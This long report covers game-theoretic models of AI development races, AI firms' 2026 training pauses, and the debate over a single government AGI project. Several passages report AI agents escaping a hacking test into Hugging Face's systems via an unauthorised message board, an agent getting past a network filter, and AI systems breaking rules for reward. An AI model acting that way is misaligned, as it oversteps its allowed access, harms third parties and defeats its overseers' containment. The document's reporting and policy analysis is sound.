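Discounted at 5 per cent a year, a bill ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project shrinks to about a twelfth of the project's cost. There is no sign that anyone on the project did this calculation, but officials who leave a problem to their grandchildren's generation are informally discounting it at a very high rate.

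The arithmetic is correct only if someone invests the $150 million, and nobody did. Civilian nuclear power came closer to setting money aside. From 1983 to 2014 utilities paid a fee on each unit of nuclear electricity into a fund for disposing of their waste, which now holds about $51 billion in Treasury securities. But according to the Energy Department's accounts, the government as a whole has set aside no assets for it. The government will have to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending to use the fund.

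### What advance accounting could have changed

American leaders might have accepted all this harm and expense if they had known about it. In 1942 they feared a German bomb, and a clean-up bill for the next century would hardly have stopped them. Many people also believe that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, which would make even $5.5 trillion worth spending. *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, ran a commentary in July 1998 calling the money "well-spent", according to a list kept by Brookings. Schwartz said he had not set out to decide whether the weapons were worth the price.

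This is a good argument for building the bomb, but not for most of the decisions that caused the damage. The country could have produced its plutonium and still stored the waste in better tanks, without leaving it untreated for decades. Officials in Nevada could have warned people about contaminated milk, as British officials did after the Windscale fire. These measures would have cost little compared with the weapons. And if the benefits did justify the harm, the government could have started compensating victims in the 1950s, when more of them were alive.

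Managers needed a rule that put some disposal cost in the production budget, so that a cheaper tank without a second steel liner no longer looked like a saving. An early estimate of that cost would certainly have been wrong, since the department's own figure for Hanford more than tripled between 2016 and 2019, but managers could have seen even from an inaccurate figure that the second liner was worth buying.

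Federal accounting now has something like that rule. According to the U.S. Treasury, the Energy Department spreads the clean-up cost of any facility contaminated since the 1997 financial year over the years that benefit from its operation. This records the cost but does not set money aside. In December 2025 Congress also required a yearly public statement of the liability at each defence nuclear facility where clean-up is already under way (U.S. Code, *Public statement of environmental liabilities*, 2025). A new weapons plant could therefore run for years before it was included.

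## Whether racing lowers safety in AI development: models and evidence, 2013 to 2026

Hanford's managers saved time by leaving their waste for others to treat. AI developers in a race could similarly save time by deploying a system before they know how to control it, and most of the people at risk would have no part in the race. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of this choice that show how competition can lower safety under stated assumptions. There is much less evidence that competition does lower safety, and most of that evidence comes from companies.

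### The model in Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

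A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that each team knows only its own capability, and that every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. With *n* teams, each one chooses

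*s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1))

The formula comes from weighing a small cut in safety, ε. Suppose every team sets *s* = *kc* for some fraction *k*.

- All *n* − 1 rivals are less capable with probability *c*ⁿ⁻¹. In those cases the team would have won anyway, so the cut costs it ε*c*ⁿ⁻¹ in extra risk of disaster.
- The cut also takes the team past any rival whose capability was up to ε/(1 − *k*) higher, which raises its chance of winning by ε(*n* − 1)*c*ⁿ⁻²/(1 − *k*).
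- Each extra win is worth *kce*, the difference between the team's own success and an equally safe success by a rival.

Setting the gain equal to the loss leaves *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, which gives the formula.

With two teams and *e* = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.8 therefore chooses 0.4. Its rival's score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the team has an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 32 per cent chance of winning safely. Raising its safety to 0.5 would reduce its chance of winning to 60 per cent and its chance of winning safely to 30 per cent. Lowering its safety to 0.3 would make it certain to win, but its chance of winning safely would also be 30 per cent.

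With two teams, the more capable one has an average capability of 2/3. Its average safety level is half of that, or 1/3, so the expected chance of disaster is 2/3. With five teams, the most capable one has an average capability of 5/6, but its average safety level is only a fifth of that, or 1/6, so the expected chance of disaster rises to 5/6.

The teams gain nothing as a group from these risks, because the most capable team wins, as it would if every team chose total safety. But if only one team chose total safety, it would lose to the others.

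The figures of 2/3 and 5/6 are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumption that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the gap between the least and most capable teams. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead, the chance of disaster with two teams would halve to 1/3. Lowering enmity, *e*, from 1 to 0.5 in the original example also reduces the chance of disaster, from 67 to 56 per cent.

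### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know more or less about everyone's capability. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Highest possible capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
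| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The chance of disaster is lowest when teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

Knowing a rival's progress can raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the race is. Suppose the maximum capability is 2, enmity is 1, and the leader is at the maximum. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses total safety. If it learns that its rival is at 1.9, it must cut its safety level to 0.1 to rule out being overtaken, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If it learns that its rival is at 0.5, it can keep total safety. Full information is worse on average in the table's second row because close races become very dangerous, even between highly capable teams.

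In real research, the team that is slightly ahead can still lose through bad luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and applied it to two states. The state with the higher score wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference in scores and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10 and more than 99 per cent when it is 50.

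Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. The 2013 model is the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead wins the race. Whether governments should reveal their progress in AI therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is (*m*), which nobody has measured. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser also affect the risk, the race became more dangerous as the loser's influence grew, because each state then relies on precautions that the other has little reason to take.

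Their historical examples are less reliable than their mathematics. They date the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak to 1982 instead of 1979 and give more than 100 deaths, while Meselson's team counted 66. They also attribute the Manhattan Project's haste partly to uncertainty about Germany, but the project did not slow down when that uncertainty ended. In the models, a leader restores its precautions as soon as it discovers that its rival is far behind, whereas real programmes have staff, contracts and promises that keep them moving.

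According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a wider gap between the leader and the state behind it raises the risk if the two are bitter enemies and lowers it if they are milder rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* explains that the risk falls between milder rivals because the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

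### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Since 2024, much of the argument has been about whether two governments that understood the danger could hold back. They could not if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, defines in the standard way: each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and defects only if it expects the other to defect.

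Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled a race between two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so neither can prevent it by holding back.

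In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind calls for the United States to race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) also make such a race extremely dangerous. Advocates of racing assume that ASI, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. On those assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival might go to war to stop a project that threatened its nuclear deterrent, and losing control of a system stronger than any army would be a catastrophe for the state that built it. Whoever did control the system could also overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

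They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with made-up payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints these last two figures in reverse, so reading it in the usual order would contradict their definition.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is more than 1/9. But if the payoff for racing alone were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

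Another of their examples shows how a cautious state could still decide to build ASI. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an ASI if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider a Chinese ASI as bad as losing control of their own, they will build one. They would not if inspections reduced the 20 per cent to less than 10, so even imperfect verification could be useful.

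Katzke and Futerman think such verification is feasible because an ASI project would need enormous data centres, which are visible to satellites. They admit verification would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. Their case is also weaker for leaders who doubt that ASI could escape control, because those leaders would expect a much larger reward from racing alone.

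### How bad a disaster would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, connects the two dilemmas in one model. Two states each choose to race or to pause. The loss from a disaster, *C*, can exceed 1, the value of winning safely. In the 2013 model *C* is in effect 0, so a team with maximum enmity never considers a disaster worse than defeat.

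Roussel and colleagues set the chance of disaster at 15 per cent if the winner has raced, and at zero if it has paused. A state does best to pause against a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*q* / (1 − *s*) − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *q* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. *s* is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85. *B* is the boost from racing, (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the result. A similar formula applies when the rival is racing. For two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9:

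| Cost of a disaster, compared with the value of winning safely | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Do what the rival does |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust dilemma. People have disagreed about where *C* lies. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton's view that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life with the first atomic test. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite ranking.

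When one state has a clear lead, it may pause while the other races. With a capability gap of 0.2 and *C* equal to 2, the state behind has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races while the leader pauses. The state behind does better to race, and the leader still does better to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this case subversion, because the leader's caution gives its less careful rival a better chance of winning.

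The model may make a pause look more attractive than a real moratorium would be, because it assumes that development continues during a pause until one state wins with a perfectly safe ASI. A real moratorium could end with the problem of control unsolved. The 15 per cent figure is also uncertain. It comes from surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

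Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful, and cite the international declaration signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, but in September 2026 President Trump was saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues also admit that treating a state as one rational actor leaves out elections and party competition, which reward short-term decisions.

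Root (2026) reached a related conclusion with another set of RAND models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In these models, adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who advocates racing, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of that lead to make its AI safe. The 2013 model partly supports him, because in that model a leader that knows it is far ahead chooses total safety.

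Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), reply that a government may not want to use its lead that way. They point out that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether ASI would share human aims. The paper does not use a formal model. The three risks in its title are that a rival could win, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of ASI altogether.

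A large lead could also increase the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would tolerate an American project only if it did not understand ASI, did not know how far the project had progressed, or thought it could win the race. In the first case, there would be no reason to race. They consider the second unlikely because the project would be so large. The third requires a close contest, which leaves no time to spare for safety. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to fighting.

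Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Political leaders may dismiss ASI as science fiction until it exists, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be reckless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take that risk again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. AI is also hard to count, unlike missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger.

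They doubt that a full race has begun. Washington has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, and they see no clear sign that China is trying to reach ASI first. If they are right, an American crash programme to beat China to ASI could prompt China to start racing.

They also suggest that governments share research on controlling AI, since no state benefits if a rival loses control of it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help in either dilemma, because a country that shares its methods is itself safer if its rival wins.

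### What AI companies did in 2026

The behaviour of frontier developers gives some evidence about the models. Anthropic, an American company, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the 2013 model with full information, in which the size of the lead determines the level of safety.

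The change shows that Anthropic was unwilling to commit to stopping alone, but not how much less safe its systems became. The company may have kept most of its safeguards even after changing its promise, and nobody can observe what it would have done without competitors.

Several months later, Anthropic and OpenAI, its main American competitor, both paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Rendall and colleagues cite this incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic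 said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

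These pauses do not fit a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. Neither company is known to have made its first pause conditional on the other's. The incidents may have raised the companies' estimates of the risk, which the simpler models treat as fixed. They also gave the companies ordinary business reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. A two-week pause might reduce a developer's lead only slightly, so these cases are weaker evidence of whether a company would stop for a year.

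Governments differ from companies in ways that could make them safer or more dangerous. A government can order all the companies in its territory to slow down together, which removes the fear that a domestic competitor will take advantage, but no authority can do the same for two rival governments. A company whose AI agents break into another firm's systems may also have to explain itself to the victim, the courts and the press, while a government could classify a similar accident.

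Government programmes sometimes pause during a race, as Apollo did after the 1967 fire. The Soviet government could see that no Apollo crews were flying. In a trust dilemma, a pause reassures a rival only if the rival can see it, and a secret AI programme would have to reveal some of its work to prove that it had paused.

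## The argument over a single government AGI project, 2024 to 2026

Most of the race models treat a country as one decision-maker, but the United States has several frontier developers, which compete with one another as well as with China. From 2024 some writers proposed merging them into a single AGI project. Supporters thought only a government could protect the technology from spies and put it under proper command. Opponents feared the project would provoke rivals or give too much power to whoever ran it. Some wanted to share control among several governments, or among shareholders around the world.

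### Aschenbrenner and the commission

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies were more likely to form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing firms, or to work as Defense Department contractors, as Boeing does, than to become government departments.

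Aschenbrenner's main argument was the danger of theft. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. He thought no company could keep its weights from Chinese intelligence once stealing them became a top priority for China. Protecting the weights would require vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly, limiting their freedom to leave and physically defending the data centres. He thought safety also depended on preventing theft, because an American developer's precautions are useless if a thief runs the same model without them.

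He also compared letting a company's chief executive control ASI to giving that executive a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, he wrote, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He argued that a single command could also use part of its lead to work on safety, while competing companies could do so only if they all agreed. He thought regulation would be too slow for a period in which someone might have to decide within days, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months.

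Aschenbrenner called his main claim a prediction and not a recommendation, but he also described the project as the only sane option. He was not confident that a government would run it competently. In his account of the Manhattan Project, officials gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his early research and then ignored a British report on the bomb for months. He took this as a reason to start early, but it is also evidence of how governments handle a technology they do not yet understand. He suggested that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials, because Congress had known so little about the bomb.

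In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the proposal as a centralised, state-led effort that would coordinate private companies. The commission's wording made speed the purpose, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the project would be able to slow down. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) devotes more than 20 pages to security, from hardware supply to staff vetting, before discussing who would command and own such a project.

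Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared Aschenbrenner's predictions with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but there had been no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. Some of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so Aschenbrenner could still prove right about the government.

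### Sabotage and concentrated power

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that rivals would try to stop the United States from building a system that could dominate them. A threatened state might hack the project, spoil its training runs or even attack its data centres. They proposed using this threat as a deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would refrain from a bid for dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt. They also wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen the American economy and its supply of chips.

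Deterrence of this kind requires each side to recognise a rival's bid for dominance. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot reveal better training methods, so a government might mistake ordinary commercial expansion for a bid or miss a real one. *The Manhattan Trap* had already warned that a race to ASI could lead to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were in effect trying to turn that danger into a source of stability. A merged project with a few enormous sites would also give an attacker fewer targets to destroy than several competing companies would.

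Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worried more about what a successful project could do at home. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they observe that developers have to sell their best systems to keep up with competitors, which gives other people access to powerful AI. A single project could withhold its best system. Rival companies also employ people with the skill and the motive to expose a competitor's misconduct. A merger would remove that outside scrutiny, making it easier for someone to train the system to secretly serve one person or faction. A president with limited time can also work more closely with one project than with five, so the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

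Hadshar and Davidson thought these changes would raise the risk of a coup and even of a permanent dictatorship. A government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could restrict the project's political spending. But officials can reverse such rules more easily than a company with competitors can stop selling and survive. They concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but stressed that they were very uncertain.

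### Sharing control among countries or shareholders

Other writers wanted to bring in more than one government. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies would train frontier models together. His closest model was the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme in which allies share the cost. He ranked this kind of project against the alternatives, with 1 as the best:

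| Property | Private companies | One government | US-led alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. He ranks a national project last for peace because other states would fear it. But an allied project might frighten China nearly as much, since he considers Chinese membership neither feasible nor desirable. He also admits the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

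Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a version in enough detail to show who would control it. The project would follow the example of Intelsat, an international satellite consortium in which countries voted roughly in proportion to what they invested. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the AGI project. Eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15 per cent, and the rest would go to other countries and to companies, which would have no votes. Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train any model without the project's permission.

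The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founders, so it would need the support of at least five of the other eight. Under the draft treaty, major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model and releasing its weights. The treaty does not list starting or pausing a training run, so the United States could decide that alone, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. All the founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, although the Americans might not accept this, according to a footnote. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may do more to make AI safe than the author first thought.

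Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI to one or more companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. China could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would still regulate the companies and could block an unsafe product, but it would promise not to seize them. To make the promise credible, a company could put some of its data centres abroad or design them to shut down unless enough countries kept sending approval signals. Bostrom hopes that foreign leaders with money in the project would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He admits shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own efforts. Storing the model weights in more countries would also give spies more places to steal them, which is the danger Aschenbrenner most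 wanted to reduce.

Another proposal, published in the national security publication Lawfare, is for a programme modelled on Apollo. It argues that AGI will be useful across the economy, like other general-purpose technologies, and will not be a "wonder weapon" that brings decisive advantage simply by existing. If so, a country might gain more by spreading AI through its industries than by secretly building AGI first. Apollo worked largely in public, but it also had a fixed goal, and everyone could see when the astronauts reached it.

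### Would a merger slow the race?

Merging the American companies would stop them from racing against one another. Hadshar and Davidson suspect the benefit would be modest, because regulation could slow the companies down without a merger and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry can improve safety when companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible.

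Companies also fear lawsuits. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that developers should pace their work. A Hindustan Times column, *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, argues that developers were already doing this because lawsuits over a dangerous product could ruin them. A government project might not face that pressure, since the immunity that defeated the Nevada fallout suits could also protect it.

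The effect on China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson point out that pooling American computing power could lengthen the country's lead and so give it time to pause later. In an invented example, the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 42, a lead of 6 months. If a merger cut the American time to 30 months and China did not react, the lead would double to 12 months. But if China merged its own developers and finished in 34 months, the lead would shrink to 4 months, and everyone would have less time to prepare. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, or China could obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips.

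Even a longer lead might not produce a pause, because a merger would let one person order a halt but give that person no extra reason to do so. Leaders who had justified the merger as the way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop. The Manhattan Project kept up its pace after Germany dropped out of the race, even though its leaders had no public promise to defend.

### Theft and outside research

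A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and closer help from the intelligence agencies. It would also be a more valuable target, and spies might try to steal from it sooner. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves, such as terrorists, than from China, which has the resources to try harder.

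The government could also protect several companies without merging them. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* reports a forecasting exercise in which participants found serious gaps in the companies' defences against espionage but doubted that the government could manage AI development directly. They thought the expertise was too specialised and scattered, and private companies were too firmly in the lead. The article proposes that the government act as a security partner instead. If the companies accepted vetting and monitoring as strict as Aschenbrenner had in mind, this would answer much of his argument about theft, but not his arguments about command and safety.

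Secrecy can also stop engineers from learning from other projects' accidents, a harm that its supporters seldom estimate. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the public learned how they had done it. According to the War on the Rocks text of Gibbons's article, the agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before they escaped through a weakness in the test system. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same weakness. If a classified project had kept this secret, engineers elsewhere might have learned as little from it as they did from the explosion at Mayak.

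A thief needs the weights or the training methods, while an outside safety researcher often needs to know how a system failed and to have supervised access to test it. A government could therefore keep the weights and training methods secret while publishing much of what it learns about failures. But attackers could use some of those reports to cause the same failures, and under the American rules for weapons data and special access programmes, officials tended to withhold more than they had to.

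### Officials, executives and the checks on both

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, the investment firm a16z makes the case against private control with a thought experiment in which a company sells the government an atomic bomb with a switch that disarms it near cities. The company keeps its own arsenal, on which it can disable the switch, and asks everyone to trust its managers. The essay applies this to Anthropic, which compares AI to nuclear weapons but has been reluctant to give the government the access it wants. Although a16z makes its money from private companies, it says the right answer is not obvious.

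Gibbons agrees that one person should not make decisions that could harm millions. Voters choose a president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The heads of AI companies have no such mandate and answer to investors. But she notes that most Americans are uncomfortable even with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. She asks for regulation of everyone involved, which does not require state ownership.

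The checks on a president work only if other people know what the president is doing, and wartime secrecy defeated even Truman's Senate committee. Company executives answer to fewer formal institutions, but courts can demand their documents, reporters can interview their staff, and employees can resign and say why. Officials are probably more accountable than executives when both work in the open, but it is much less clear that they would still be if their project were classified.

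Bostrom questions whether a national project would be representative, since an American one would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people. He compares it with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If a fraction *f* of people hold equal stakes and nobody else has any, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. Americans make up about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project in which every American had an equal stake would score 0.96. Bostrom estimates that share ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

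The comparison works better for profits than for control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1 share in every 100, they would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 per cent. Foreign shareholders would then collect dividends but be unable to block decisions. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be spread widely, but founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with extra votes.

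His stronger point is that a company and a government can check each other. The government can forbid a dangerous product, and the company can refuse an improper demand and defend itself in court. A merged project would weaken both checks. It would also make the government responsible both for building AGI and for deciding whether it was safe, the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had.

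### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Gibbons doubts that the Manhattan Project is a good model for a government AGI project, because companies lead AI development and the technology has many uses and no single finishing point.

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the bomb project and AI development "polar opposites" because the American government started the bomb project. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main organisations, intellectual property and investment in AI are private. A government would have to buy, persuade or compel companies that already exist. The bomb project also relied on a private company, DuPont, to build Hanford, but DuPont worked for a token fee, while today's AI developers depend on investors who expect enormous profits.

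This could also make an AI programme harder to stop. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, reports a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, but ending the AI boom might. A tax-funded state project would depend less on share prices, an argument for public money that Aschenbrenner does not make. If the government used private capital through a joint venture, as he expected, the pressure from investors would remain.

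AI's many uses weaken the case for bringing all of it into a closed government project. A government can keep a fighter aircraft's software secret without owning every computer factory, and it might protect military AI in the same way. A commenter on the forum post *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable* replies that AI has a choke point that electricity and aviation lacked. A thief who copies the weights of an AGI system gets most of what its developer spent years making, so the government will want to guard them whatever people use the system for. This is a good reason to guard the most capable models, but not to take over the companies that use weaker ones.

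Writers also disagree about whether governments could track AI as they track nuclear material. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian account of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, says that nuclear materials are much easier to monitor than the components of AI. Belfield points out that many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies, while each item on an international list of controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Both can be right, because the chip factories are easy to find but a stolen model can travel over the internet, and better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

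The lack of a finishing point may matter most for a crash programme, where managers accept extra risk because the emergency is supposed to end. Managers of the atomic bomb and Moon programmes knew they had succeeded after the Trinity test and the Moon landing. AGI is a matter of degree, and under Forethought's draft treaty a committee of experts would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached it. Without an agreed end, leaders could keep emergency secrecy and reduced safety margins from one model to the next, as managers of the nuclear weapons plants kept them after the war.

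The lessons about compartmentation and about agencies that judge their own safety still apply despite these differences. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) draws one practical lesson from nuclear history: governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international institutions.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

During 2026 the discussion widened from a secret defence project to public ownership in general. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, commented on nationalisation in March, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership in October. Others proposed that the public hold equity in AI companies.

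Nationalising AI developers and merging them are separate choices, although people often discuss them together. A government could own several developers and let them compete, or it could merge them under contract and leave the shares in private hands. The dangers that Hadshar and Davidson describe come mostly from having one project, whoever owns it. Public ownership mainly changes who receives the profits and who appoints the managers.

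A minority stake would be the smallest step. It would give the public a share of the gains, and a seat on the board, if included, would let the government learn more about the company. Bostrom's model allows for such a stake, and he would welcome state investment funds and pension funds among the owners. But a government that profits from a company's sales has a reason to regulate it gently. Having an independent fund hold the stake would reduce this conflict, but also the government's influence.

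Full public ownership would remove the pressure from private investors, but Bostrom argues that it would leave everyone outside the owning country with no say and give rivals more reason to build their own AGI. He also warns that enormous profits and job losses could make AI companies a tempting political target, and that a government might seize one for reasons unrelated to safety. He proposes giving so many influential people a financial interest in the companies that they would resist a seizure. Those people might also resist a justified seizure, or strict regulation that lowered the value of their shares.

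The government could also end up in charge of frontier AI while the argument over a single project is still unresolved. According to the Hindustan Times column, investors will stop funding frontier research if companies cannot sell the results or if free Chinese models undercut their prices, and the national security state would then probably "engulf top-tier AI". The government would have to decide quickly which failing companies to rescue, leaving officials little time to negotiate who could inspect the work or order it to stop.

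## Proposed safeguards for a government AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for who could inspect a government AGI project and who could stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes the US government has already merged AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. Her seven safeguards draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and on practices in aviation, car-making and nuclear power. Nobody has tried them together or on an AI project of this kind.

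### The seven safeguards

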